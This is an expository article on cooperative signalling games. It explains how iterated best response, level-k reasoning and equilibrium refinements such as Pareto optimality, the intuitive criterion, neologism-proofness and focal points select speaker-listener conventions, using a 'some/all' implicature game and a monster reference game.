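# Iterated best response and level-k reasoning in cooperative signalling games, and how speaker-listener equilibria are selected

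## Signalling games and best responses

A signalling game models communication between two players, a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows a fact that the listener does not and sends a message, and the listener has to respond after seeing only the message. In the cooperative version, both players gain if the listener understands and neither gains otherwise, so neither has a reason to deceive. They can still fail, because many ways of matching messages to facts would serve them equally well and they have to settle on the same one. Iterated best response is one account of how they might do this. A player starts from the literal meanings of the words, works out the best reply to a partner who speaks or listens literally, then the best reply to that reply, and so on. People stop at different depths, and level-k reasoning is the theory that assigns each player a depth, k.

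The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), came to signalling games from a puzzle about language. Everyone agrees that words get their meanings by convention, but people never met to agree on those meanings, and they would have needed a language to make the first agreement. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) retells his starting example. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see how the British army is coming, but Paul Revere, who has to prepare the defence, cannot. The sexton hangs one lantern in the tower if the army comes by land and two if it comes by sea, and Revere acts accordingly. One lantern for sea and two for land would have worked just as well, provided that both men used that code.

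### The parts of a game

Franke (2011), in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, writes such a game down in the form that linguists use. Besides the two players it has these parts:

- states, the ways the world might be (by land, by sea), of which the speaker knows the actual one;
- prior probabilities, which measure how likely the listener thinks each state is before any message arrives;
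- messages, from which the speaker picks one;
- interpretations, the responses open to the listener;
- payoffs, a number for each player for every combination of state, message and interpretation.

Franke simplifies the responses and payoffs to model conversation. The listener's response is a guess at the state, and both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A game like this, in which both players always receive the same payoff, is called a common-payoff game. Lewis calls it pure coordination and places it at the opposite end of a range from pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A modeller can make the payoffs differ slightly by subtracting a penalty from the speaker's payoff for long or awkward messages. These penalties are usually small, so that the speaker still does better with a heavily penalised message the listener understands than with a lightly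 penalised one that fails.

A listener's "choosing an interpretation" can be understood in several ways. In *RSA vs IBR*, a blog post on two models of this kind, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers whether the listener comes to believe that the state holds, acts as if it did, or accepts it as common ground for the rest of the conversation. He finds Franke's account unclear on this point. The question does not arise when the listener must take a specific action, such as pointing at an object, and one of the two games below is of that kind.

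Unlike lantern signals, which mean nothing until two people settle on a code, words already have meanings fixed by a shared language when a conversation begins. Models of conversation therefore add a literal meaning for each message, which is the set of states in which the message is true.

In Franke's example, Bubu remarks that all of his friends are metalheads, and Kiki replies, "Some of my friends are too." The resulting game, called Game A here, has two states, one in which some but not all of Kiki's friends are metalheads and one in which all of them are. There is no state in which none are, because Kiki's sentence would then be false. Three friends out of ten and seven out of ten count as one state, since they can't be distinguished using the two messages, "some" and "all". The states are equally likely, which is Franke's default when the listener has no reason to think one state more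 likely.

| Game A | State: some but not all | State: all |
|---|---|---|
| "some" | true | true |
| "all" | false | true |

The payoffs do not depend on whether the message is true. If Kiki said "all" when only some of her friends were metalheads, and Bubu guessed the right state anyway, both would get 1. Literal meaning matters only because it shapes what the players expect of each other.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

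A speaker's strategy gives a message for each state, and a listener's strategy gives an interpretation for each message. Together they make a strategy pair. In Game A the speaker chooses between two messages in each of two states, so the speaker has four possible strategies. The listener also has four, which makes sixteen pairs.

To compare pairs one needs their average payoff. In the formula of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature*, slightly relabelled, it is

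EU(S, L) = Σ P(t) × U(t, S(t), L(S(t))),

where the sum runs over all states t, P(t) is the prior probability of t, S(t) is the message the speaker sends in t, and L(S(t)) is what the listener makes of that message. When the only payoffs are 1 and 0, this is simply how often the players succeed.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given a belief about what the partner does. Suppose a listener in Game A believes that the speaker always says "some" in the state some-but-not-all, and says "some" by mistake one time in ten in the state all. On hearing "some", the listener uses Bayes' rule and multiplies each state's prior probability by the chance of that message in that state, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for some-but-not-all and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for all. The odds are ten to one, so the best response is to guess some-but-not-all. A listener who believed that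 the speaker had swapped the two words would do best to interpret "some" as all, despite the word's usual meaning.

How sure a player has to be depends on the payoffs when coordination fails. Lewis gives a coordination problem in which one joint choice gives each player 3 and the other gives each 1. If the first player tries for the 3 and the second does not, both lose 26. In the opposite mismatch, both get 0. Trying for the 3 is therefore a best response for the first player only if he is more than 90% confident that the second will do the same. In Game A every failure has the same payoff, so the listener chooses the more likely state.

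An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a strategy pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Lewis describes it from the players' point of view: "No one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose." Three strategy pairs from Game A show the range.

Suppose the speaker says "some" in the state some-but-not-all and "all" in the state all, and the listener interprets accordingly. They always succeed, so neither can do better by changing strategy. An equilibrium like this one, in which the listener always identifies the state correctly, is called a signalling system.

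Suppose the speaker now says "some" in both states while the listener interprets messages as before. They succeed half the time. The speaker could raise this to 100% by switching to "all" in the state all, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

Finally, suppose the speaker says "some" in both states and the listener guesses some-but-not-all on hearing either word. They again succeed half the time, but now neither can improve on this by changing strategy alone. The listener would make the same guess if the speaker switched words, and has no better guess to make because "some" is said in two equally likely states. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends the same message in different states and information is lost. Game A has other equilibria, and the problem of which one the players will or should reach is called equilibrium selection.

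### What the listener adds to the words

People who hear Kiki's reply conclude that not all of her friends are metalheads, though her words do not entail this. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of what he called implicatures, which are things a listener infers beyond the literal meaning. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B has not called the friend dishonest, but A will reasonably take B to think he might be.

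Grice's explanation starts from the idea that conversation is cooperative, in that people talking to one another usually share some purpose and expect each other's contributions to suit it. In particular, they expect a speaker to be as informative as the purpose requires. Grice's comparison is that if I need four screws while mending a car, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for something the speaker must have had in mind that would make it cooperative. The speaker can cancel this inference, as Kiki could by adding "in fact, all of them are" without contradicting herself.

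In the case of "some", Kiki could have said "All of mine too", which would have told Bubu more and been relevant enough for small talk. She most likely didn't say it because it would have been false. Franke notes that this inference assumes Kiki knows the facts about her friends; otherwise Bubu may only conclude that she does not believe that all of them are metalheads. Signalling games build in this assumption, because the speaker always knows the state. The inference also depends on which other messages Kiki might have sent. If "some but not all of my friends" had been available, her not saying it would have been equally good evidence that all of them are metalheads, and Bubu would have had no reason to prefer either conclusion. The modeller's choice of messages is therefore a substantive claim.

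Grice wanted to show that people who care about the aims of conversation have good reason to meet these expectations, but he admitted he could not yet do so. Game theory makes the problem more precise by treating the implicature as the listener's half of a strategy pair (interpret "some" as "some but not all"). The question is then whether rational players would arrive at that pair.

### A second game, with objects

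Game B is a reference game, in which the speaker has to pick out one of several visible objects with a restricted set of messages. It is adapted from Degen and Franke's experiments in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions*. Participants saw three creatures at a time, each wearing a hat or a scarf, and could name only one feature, either a kind of monster or a kind of hat, so they had no message for the scarf. The three objects in Game B are a purple monster with a red hat (the target), a green monster with a red hat (the competitor) and a purple monster with a scarf (the distractor), and the speaker is equally likely to mean any of them. The original also included a fourth message, true of none of the objects, which Game B leaves out.

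| Game B | Target: purple monster, red hat | Competitor: green monster, red hat | Distractor: purple monster, scarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red hat" | true | true | false |
| "green monster" | false | true | false |
| "purple monster" | true | false | true |

Here the states are objects, and an interpretation is a choice of object. With three messages and three objects, each player has 27 strategies, so there are 729 strategy pairs.

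Both messages that are true of the target are also true of another object. A listener who hears "red hat" can still reason that the speaker probably meant the target, because "green monster" would have identified the competitor unambiguously. If speakers use "red hat" for the target, "purple monster" is left for the distractor. Degen and Franke call this the complex condition because it requires two successive steps of the kind of reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all".

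### How far literal talk gets

Level-0 players do not reason about their partner, so their performance is a baseline for judging how much such reasoning helps. The literal speaker, S0, picks at random among the messages that are true in the actual state. The literal listener, L0, picks at random among the states in which the message is true.

In Game A, when the state is some-but-not-all, S0 can truthfully say only "some". L0 then guesses between two states and is right half the time. When the state is all, S0 says "all" half the time, which always succeeds, and "some" half the time, which succeeds half the time. The success rate in this state is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. The two states are equally likely, so the overall success rate is the average of ½ and ¾, or ⅝ (62.5%).

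The same sum for Game B has three rows:

| Object meant | What S0 says | How often L0 picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "red hat" or "purple monster", ½ each | ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½ |
| Competitor | "red hat" or "green monster", ½ each | ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ |
| Distractor | "purple monster" | ½ |

The average is 7/12, or about 58%.

With no message, a listener would be right 50% of the time in Game A and 33% in Game B. Literal communication improves on this, more in Game B than in Game A, but it leaves many avoidable failures, since each game has a signalling system that always succeeds. In Game A, two-thirds of the failures happen in the state some-but-not-all, where S0 already sends the only true message. A truthful speaker cannot prevent these failures, so the listener has to interpret "some" as meaning more than it literally does.

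### Two players who have never met

People who interact regularly can settle on one equilibrium by habit. Lewis describes how the telephone company in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume a call, one party had to ring and the other had to wait. Residents soon adopted the practice that the original caller rang back, though a rule that the other party or the older one rang back would have worked as well. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a recurring problem of this kind is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. In a signalling game, a convention is then a strategy pair that both players expect each other to follow, even though another pair would also have worked.

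Lewis considers explicit agreement, precedent, and salience as possible sources of such expectations. A solution is salient when it stands out from the rest, so that each player expects the other to notice it. Strangers have no agreement or shared history. If they speak the same language, they share literal meaning, but that is not enough to settle which pair they will play in Games A and B.

Just thinking harder about the partner doesn't help either. As Schwarz points out, the code a speaker should use depends on the code the speaker thinks the listener will use, which depends on what the listener expects of the speaker, and so on without end. As Schwarz reads him, Franke stops the regress by making each imagined partner a little less sophisticated than the last, down to a level-0 player who relies only on literal meaning.

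Linguists and psychologists may study equilibrium selection to predict what a speaker and a listener will do when they first meet, including their mistakes. For that purpose, a theory that finds the best pair of strategies is a poor one if people don't play them. Designers may instead want to choose strategies that succeed. Any signalling system will do if the designer writes both the speaker's and the listener's strategies. A designer who writes only one of them also has to predict what the partner will do, because even a perfect code can fail with a partner who uses a different one.

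## Why several strategy pairs are equilibria, and what standard criteria can select

Game A is small enough to list every equilibrium by hand. The table shows how often each of its sixteen strategy pairs succeeds. Each speaker strategy lists the message for the state some-but-not-all (shortened to "not all"), then the message for the state all. Each listener strategy lists the guess after "some", then the guess after "all".

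| Speaker says | Listener guesses not all, all | Listener guesses all, not all | Listener always guesses not all | Listener always guesses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some", "all" | **1** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| "all", "some" | 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ |
| "some", "some" | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |
| "all", "all" | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |

A strategy pair is an equilibrium if there is no higher number in its column, where only the speaker's strategy changes, or in its row, where only the listener's does. The table shows the six equilibria in bold.

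The top-left cell is the intuitive pair, in which Kiki uses "some" for some-but-not-all and "all" for all. The other cell with a 1 is the reversed pair, in which Kiki says "all" when only some of her friends are metalheads and "some" when all of them are, and Bubu decodes her accordingly. They always succeed with this pair, although Kiki's sentence is false half the time. The remaining four are pooling equilibria.

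Players can also randomise. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same game with a payoff of 2 for success. In one further equilibrium, the speaker and the listener each toss a coin to choose between the intuitive and the reversed code. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues find this equilibrium implausible, but it satisfies the standard refinements, which are extra conditions game theorists use to narrow down a list of equilibria.

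Game B has 729 pairs, so it is quicker to go through the 27 speaker strategies, find the listener's best responses to each, and check whether the speaker would still want to keep the strategy. Suppose the speaker says "red hat" for both the target and the competitor, and "purple monster" for the distractor. On hearing "red hat", the listener can do no better than pick one of the two, say the target. A speaker who means the competitor then always fails, and would switch to "green monster" if that worked. So the pair is an equilibrium only if the listener would misread "green monster", for example as the target. Planning to misread it never lowers the listener's payoff, because the speaker never says "green monster". In this equilibrium it is a surprise message, one that the listener believes the speaker will never send. Several of the criteria below restrict how a listener may interpret such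 a message.

### Counting the perfect codes

In a game with n states, n messages and n interpretations, a signalling system needs a different message for every state. The speaker can use any of the n messages for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives n! possible codes. Exactly one listener strategy decodes each code, so there are 2 signalling systems in Game A, 6 in Game B, and 3,628,800 in a game with ten states.

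If two strangers each pick one of these codes independently and at random, the listener guesses right with probability 1/n, because whatever message the speaker sends, the listener's code is equally likely to assign it to any of the n states. With three states, the strangers have the same code one time in six, agree on exactly one message half the time, and agree on none one time in three, so their average success rate is 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

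If the states are equally likely, this is no better than guessing without any message. If they are not, it is worse than always guessing the most likely one. Because the speaker's and listener's perfect codes may not match, it is also worse than literal talk, which is ambiguous but shared. Literal talk succeeded 62.5% of the time in Game A and 58% in Game B.

Gordon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy. Message indeterminacy is the arbitrariness of which word goes with which state. For example, a white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. Type-action indeterminacy concerns how much information gets through, as when the same game has both a pooling equilibrium and a signalling system. They regard type-action indeterminacy as the fundamental problem, since French and Polish speakers call the same houses white, even though their words differ. That is reasonable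 when both players already speak the same language, but message indeterminacy is the whole difficulty when a French speaker talks to a Polish speaker and neither knows the other's language.

### Criteria based on payoffs

A strategy pair is Pareto-optimal if no other pair makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In a common-payoff game, this means that no other pair has a higher payoff. The game theorist Prashant Parikh proposed keeping only the Pareto-optimal equilibria. In Game A, this removes all four pooling pairs and the coin-tossing equilibrium, but leaves both the intuitive pair and the reversed pair, which each have a payoff of 1.

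A criterion that uses only payoffs and probabilities must either accept both the intuitive pair and the reversed pair or reject both, because swapping the words "some" and "all" throughout the table turns one pair into the other without changing any payoff. Crawford's *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017) makes the general point that standard refinements based on payoffs cannot determine what costless messages mean.

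Message costs can make one equilibrium better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Parikh's criterion to the contrast between "John killed the sheriff" and "John caused the sheriff to die". The short form suggests an ordinary, deliberate killing and the long one something more roundabout. Suppose the ordinary kind has probability 0.8, being understood is worth 1, and the long form costs 0.1. Using the long form for the unusual case gives an average payoff of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and using it for the ordinary case gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Both codes are equilibria, because a speaker who switched forms to avoid the 0.1 cost would be misunderstood and lose 1. Only the first code is Pareto-optimal, so Parikh's criterion selects it.

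The criterion breaks the tie only if the words differ in cost and the states differ in probability. If the two states were equally likely, both codes would have an average cost of 0.05, and the criterion would again fail to select one. It can't break the tie in Game A, where the words are about equally short and the states are equally likely.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) distinguished two ways in which one equilibrium can be better than another. It is payoff-dominant if it pays every player more. It is risk-dominant, roughly, if its strategies are best responses to a wider range of beliefs about the partner. The two can conflict, and Crawford's example is the Stag Hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only together:

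| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| You hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In this stag hunt, hunting stag gives you 9 if your partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare gives you 8 if your partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both players do better when both hunt stag. But if your partner hunts stag with probability p, your expected payoff is 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better only if p is above 7/8. If your partner chooses by coin toss, stag averages 4.5 and hare 7.5.

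Crawford reports that when subjects face games like this for the first time, without talking beforehand, most choose hare, the cautious option, and a few choose stag. The overall mixture of choices matches none of the equilibria. When subjects can learn from clear precedents, almost all end up in some equilibrium. So an equilibrium's higher payoff does not by itself show that strangers will play it.

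In Game A, neither kind of dominance decides between the intuitive and the reversed pair. Both give the same payoff, and a player choosing between them should follow whichever code the partner is more than 50% likely to use. The two criteria don't conflict in the comparison with pooling either. Suppose Bubu is unsure whether Kiki follows the intuitive code or says "some" every time. Interpreting her words by the intuitive code is at least as good for him as always guessing some-but-not-all, and better if she follows the code.

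That changes if the listener has a safe alternative. Suppose Bubu can decline to guess, which gives both players 0.7 for certain. There is now an equilibrium in which Kiki always says "some" and Bubu always declines. Successful communication still gives both players 1, but Bubu should act on Kiki's words only if he is more than 70% sure which code she is using. If he thinks the intuitive and reversed codes are equally likely, he should decline. The risk illustrated by the Stag Hunt is therefore relevant when a listener can ask again, wait, or fall back on a default.

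### Criteria based on surprise messages

Games A and B are cheap-talk games, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Much of the work on refinements began with games in which they do. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed restricting what a listener may believe after a message that no speaker sends in equilibrium. Their best-known restriction is the intuitive criterion. According to *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, an equilibrium fails if some other message would benefit a speaker in one state, provided the listener took it to come from that state, but could not benefit a speaker in any other state, whatever the listener believed.

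In one pooling pair, Kiki always says "some" and Bubu always guesses some-but-not-all. When all her friends are metalheads, Kiki gets 0, but she would get 1 if she said "all" and Bubu concluded that all of them were metalheads. When some but not all are metalheads, she already gets 1 and cannot gain by saying "all". So Bubu should take an unexpected "all" to mean that all her friends are metalheads. Kiki should then say "all" when that is true, which rules out the pooling pair.

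The same reasoning gives an odd result for the pooling pair in which Kiki always says "some" and Bubu always guesses all. Here the speaker in the some-but-not-all state is the one who could gain by deviating, so if Bubu unexpectedly hears "all", he should conclude that not all of her friends are metalheads. This inference doesn't depend on literal meaning, and it moves the players toward the reversed code.

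Even the elimination of pooling is less secure than it seems. Lai and Lim (2018) explain in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* that any cheap-talk equilibrium with unused messages has an equivalent in which the speaker uses every message and the outcome is the same. In Game A, suppose Kiki tosses a coin between "some" and "all" in both states and Bubu always guesses some-but-not-all. The words carry no information, and the two succeed half the time. Neither word would surprise Bubu, so the intuitive criterion has nothing to apply to. Lai and Lim conclude that the criterion has no selection power in cheap-talk games. For games with costly messages, they cite two experiments from the early 1990s in which subjects' behaviour broadly supported it.

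Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumed that the players share a language rich enough to include, for any set of states, an unused message that literally means "the state is one of these". Such a message, which he called a neologism, is credible if a speaker in any of the states it names would strictly gain from having it believed, and a speaker in any other state would not. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

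With this richer language, all four pooling pairs in Game A fail. The listener always guesses the same state, so a speaker in the other state gets 0 and would gain by announcing that state if the listener believed it. A speaker in the guessed state would lose by making the same announcement. Lai and Lim's coin-tossing version also fails, because Farrell assumes that unused messages are always available. He considered it implausible that speakers would spread one meaning over every available expression, and a slight preference for short messages would be enough to stop them.

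Farrell's assumption affects how many pooling pairs fail. With only the words "some" and "all", just one of the four fails, the one in which Kiki always says "some" and Bubu always guesses some-but-not-all.

The reversed pair survives in either case because both players already get the maximum payoff in every state, so no speaker could strictly gain from any announcement, even a clear "some but not all". The same is true of every signalling system in a common-payoff game. Farrell's criterion is based on the literal meaning of unused messages and leaves open what the messages in use mean. Farrell also pointed out that in some games no equilibrium passes the criterion.

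Lai and Lim tested whether neologism-proofness predicts behaviour in games where the players' interests partly conflict. The speaker was in state s or t, and the listener could take a safe action or one of two actions suited to s and t. If the speaker revealed the state and the listener acted on it, the speaker got 20. In one game, the safe action gave the speaker 30 in either state. In the other, it gave the speaker 50 in s and 10 in t.

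Some speakers could also say "I won't tell you my type", which, if believed, leads the listener to take the safe action. In the first game, speakers in both states want that, so the message is credible and full revelation is not neologism-proof. In the second game, only a speaker in s wants it, so the message is not credible. Subjects played the fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and speakers departed from it roughly as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence that people understand when an unexpected message is credible, but it is not evidence about the reversed pair.

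### A wrong code made of true sentences

Requiring the speaker to be truthful rules out the reversed pair in Game A, because Kiki says something false in it. In Game B, the distractor's only true message is "purple monster", which leaves "red hat" for the target and "green monster" for the competitor. Only one of the six signalling systems is therefore truthful, and it is the intended one. Truthfulness and Pareto optimality together pick out the desired pair in both games.

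They don't always. Franke considers the sentence "You may take an apple or a pear", which people normally understand as permission to take whichever they like. His game has three states and three messages:

| | Only the apple allowed | Only the pear allowed | Either allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may take an apple" | true | false | true |
| "You may take a pear" | false | true | true |
| "You may take an apple or a pear" | true | true | true |

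In the intuitive code, "an apple" means that only the apple is allowed, "a pear" means that only the pear is allowed, and "an apple or a pear" means that either is. Franke contrasts this with a code in which the speaker says "an apple or a pear" when only the apple is allowed, "a pear" when only the pear is allowed, and "an apple" when either is. English speakers do not talk like this, but every sentence is true in the state where the speaker uses it, and a listener who knows the code always infers the correct state.

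This wrong pair is an equilibrium and passes each test. It is truthful, and it is Pareto-optimal because it has the maximum payoff. The speaker uses all three messages, so neologism-proofness and the intuitive criterion have no surprise messages to apply to. By symmetry, exchanging the apple and the pear gives a third truthful code, so truthfulness only narrows the six signalling systems to three.

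Franke gives another reason against building truthfulness into the rules. He argues that how far a listener can trust a message's conventional meaning depends on how far the players' interests conflict, so the analysis should derive that trust. He thinks equilibrium refinements give conventional meaning the wrong role.

### Selection when interests partly conflict

Some arguments do select informative equilibria, even in a harder setting than Games A and B. Gordon and colleagues study the standard economic model of a biased adviser. In their worked example, the adviser knows a number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to t, and the adviser wants one equal to t + 0.05. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the listener believed the adviser, the adviser would exaggerate. In equilibrium, the adviser can still report which of a few intervals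 contains t.

This example has equilibria with one, two or three intervals. The most informative has boundaries at 4/30 and 14/30, and the listener responds to each report with the midpoint of its interval (2/30, 9/30 or 22/30). An adviser at a boundary is indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. At t = 4/30, for instance, the adviser's ideal action is about 0.183, equally far from 2/30 and 9/30.

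Suppose that the messages have a commonly known order from low to high, that advisers with a higher t never send a lower message, and that listeners never respond to a higher message with a lower action. If every adviser sends the middle of three messages, these restrictions imply that only an adviser at t = 0 could send the lowest message and only one at t = 1 could send the highest. The listener must therefore respond to these messages with 0 and 1. Advisers with a high t now prefer the highest message, the listener adjusts, and the uninformative equilibrium breaks down.

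Players who repeatedly best-respond to each other in this way converge on the three-interval equilibrium from any starting point that respects the order. The proof uses the two sequences that start from the lowest and highest possible strategies. Every other sequence stays between these two, which here converge to the same limit. Repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another also selects this equilibrium. The general result requires enough messages and a regularity condition on preferences; without the condition, the starting point can affect where the process ends.

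That improves on type-action indeterminacy, but the meanings come from the assumed order. In the paper's own version of Game A, if a listener might use the reversed code, following the intuitive code can give the speaker 0 where pooling gives half the maximum, so the elimination of dominated strategies cannot begin. Once the reversed strategies are removed for both players, the intuitive pair is at least as good as pooling against everything that remains. If the players had agreed on the opposite order, the same argument would select the reversed pair.

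Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, found the same dependence with a listener who could take two messages either literally or in the opposite sense. Swapping the names of the messages doesn't change the listener's set of strategies, and Lo gets a unique prediction only by assuming that nobody uses the opposite sense. *Meaningful Talk*, by Jorge Streb and Gustavo Torrens, takes a more direct approach and changes the definition of equilibrium so that messages can convey information only through their literal meaning. Either assumption may be reasonable for people who share a language. An order is harder to find in Game B, where nobody would rank "red hat" above or below "green monster".

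### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling instead relied on what Lewis later called salience. A focal point is an option that stands out even when nothing in the payoffs makes it special. It breaks the symmetry between equilibria through features the payoff table leaves out, such as names, positions or colours.

Schelling tried the idea on small groups. In one problem, two people had to name heads or tails without communicating, and won money only if they matched. Matching on heads paid one of them more, and matching on tails paid the other more. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other. A pair drawn at random from these people, one from each role, would match about 58% of the time, against 50% for people tossing coins. *Focal points in pure coordination games* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested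 the idea under controlled conditions, in games where every way of matching pays the same, and also found that people matched more often than they would by choosing at random.

Focal points are fragile, though. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that when the two players preferred different options, even by as little as two percent, they could match less often than if they had chosen at random. Players also find it harder to match when several options are prominent. It is unclear how people find a focal point. *Focal points revisited* (2017) contrasts two explanations. Players may ask what would be best for them to do as a team, or each may respond to a partner they assume is choosing at random.

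Literal meaning is the obvious candidate for selecting an equilibrium in Games A and B. In Game A it favours the intuitive pair, since "all" is false in one of the two states. It doesn't settle Game B so directly, because the words "red hat" don't distinguish the target from the competitor. The players can start from literal meaning, as Franke proposes, but they still have to reason from there to the target.

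## Computing successive best responses from literal meaning

To run iterated best response, a modeller has to specify how a player who does not reason about the partner behaves, and how players at each higher level respond to the level below. The rest is mechanical, and in Games A and B it only requires counting entries in a truth table, which is much less work than checking Game B's 729 strategy pairs.

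### The player at the bottom

Level-k models come from economics, where researchers mostly apply them to games without communication. The level-0 player in these games usually picks at random from all the options. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, survey these models and point out that they can work even if nobody behaves this way. Level-0 is a level-1 player's simple model of other people, and researchers usually estimate that few or no real players are level-0.

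A level-0 speaker who chooses words at random would be no use in a signalling game. If Bubu thinks that Kiki tosses a coin between "some" and "all" whatever the facts, he learns nothing from her words, and any guess is as good as any other. If Kiki expects him to guess at random, she has no reason to prefer either word, so she may as well toss a coin, and further reasoning changes nothing. For communication, Crawford and colleagues therefore let level-0 players follow literal meaning, so the speaker tells the truth and the listener believes it. These are S0 and L0, who succeeded 62.5% of the time in Game A and 58% in Game B.

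Starting from the literal speaker, S0, gives the chain S0, L1, S2, L3 and so on, while starting from the literal listener, L0, gives L0, S1, L2, S3 and so on. Franke computes both. Some related accounts use only the literal listener, but he knew of no good reason to leave out the literal speaker and preferred to check that the prediction is the same for both. The check matters because, as he also notes, the two chains need not reach the same result.

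He adds a tie-breaking assumption, which he calls "truth ceteris paribus" (truth, other things being equal), that players keep to the literal meaning when they are otherwise indifferent. This is weaker than requiring truthfulness, because a player who could gain by departing from the literal meaning would do so.

A listener may receive a message it didn't expect. Suppose a speaker can report rain, snow or sun with a single word each, and can also say "rain or snow". A listener who expects only the single words can't apply Bayes' rule to "rain or snow", because it had probability zero in every state. The payoffs alone would allow the listener to take it to mean sun. With a tie-breaker that favours literal meaning, the listener takes it to mean rain or snow.

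The other is a state the speaker cannot communicate. If the listener would misinterpret every message, all messages fail equally, and the speaker picks a true one.

### The update rules

Franke's players also have unbiased beliefs, meaning that they consider all the strategies a partner at the level below might use equally likely. For games with equally likely states, no message costs, and a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, the whole procedure is as follows.

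1. Start with S0 by listing, for each state, every message that is true in it. Or start with L0 by listing, for each message, every state in which it is true.
2. When it is the speaker's turn, take each state and find the messages that the listener might interpret as that state. Keep the message with the fewest possible interpretations, or all of them if several tie. If there is no such message, keep every message that is true in the state.
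3. When it is the listener's turn, take each message and find the states in which the speaker might send it. Keep the state in which the speaker has the fewest messages to choose from, or all of them if several tie. If there is no such state, keep every state in which the message is true.
4. Alternate until both players' lists stop changing.

Counting works because unbiased beliefs treat the options as equally likely. If the listener might interpret a message in three ways, one of them correct, the speaker's chance of success is one in three, so a message with only two interpretations is better. The listener, in turn, expects a speaker with two possible messages in a state to send each half the time, and a speaker with three to send each a third of the time. By Bayes' rule, with equal priors, the most likely state is the one where the speaker had the fewest possible messages.

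If the states are almost equally likely, the priors only break ties. Franke proves this for games with n messages in which the least likely state is more than (n − 1)/n times as likely as the most likely one (two-thirds for three messages). If the priors are further apart, the modeller may have to calculate the probabilities in full.

In these games, players at every level stay within the literal meaning of messages. L0 interprets a message only as a state in which it is true, so only true messages can convey the state to L0, and S1 chooses among those. L2 then considers only states in which S1 might have sent the message, and so on up the chain. Reasoning can therefore narrow "some" to "some but not all", but it can't turn "all" into "not all". The procedure can never produce the reversed pair in Game A, even though that pair passed every payoff criterion.

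### Games A and B

In Game A, S0 says "some" when only some of her friends are metalheads, and chooses "some" or "all" with equal probability when all of them are. If both states are equally likely beforehand, L1 hears "some" and assigns probability 2/3 to some-but-not-all and 1/3 to all, so L1 guesses some-but-not-all. L1 interprets "all" as all, since S0 says it only in that state. These are the usual English interpretations of both words, and they stay the same after S2 and L3.

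The chain from L0 is just as short. L0 might interpret "some" as either state but interprets "all" only as all. S1 therefore says "all" when all of them are metalheads, because L0 is sure to interpret it correctly, and "some" when only some are, because L0 would never interpret "all" that way. L2 then interprets "all" as all and "some" as some but not all.

Franke concludes from L1 that simple implicatures can follow from truthfulness and a rational listener alone. Grice explained the inference from "some" to "not all" by the expectation that speakers are as informative as the conversation requires. L1 has no such expectation and assumes that the speaker picks a true message at random. L1 still infers "not all", because "some" is the only true message when some but not all holds, and one of two true messages when all holds. This shows that Grice's assumption isn't necessary for the inference,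 but not that people do without it. L2 draws the same inference from the more Gricean belief that the speaker chose the clearest word.

Game B takes one more step. The chain from S0 runs like this:

| Player | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 says | "red hat" or "purple monster" | "red hat" or "green monster" | "purple monster" |
| L1 chooses it after | "red hat" (tied) | "red hat" (tied), "green monster" | "purple monster" |
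| S2 says | "red hat" | "green monster" | "purple monster" |
| L3 chooses it after | "red hat" | "green monster" | "purple monster" |

L1 can't tell whether "red hat" means the target or the competitor, because S0 has two messages for each. L1 takes "purple monster" to mean the distractor, because it is S0's only message for the distractor but one of two for the target. S2 therefore uses "red hat" for the target, since "purple monster" would lead L1 to the distractor. For the competitor, S2 uses "green monster", which is safer than the ambiguous "red hat".

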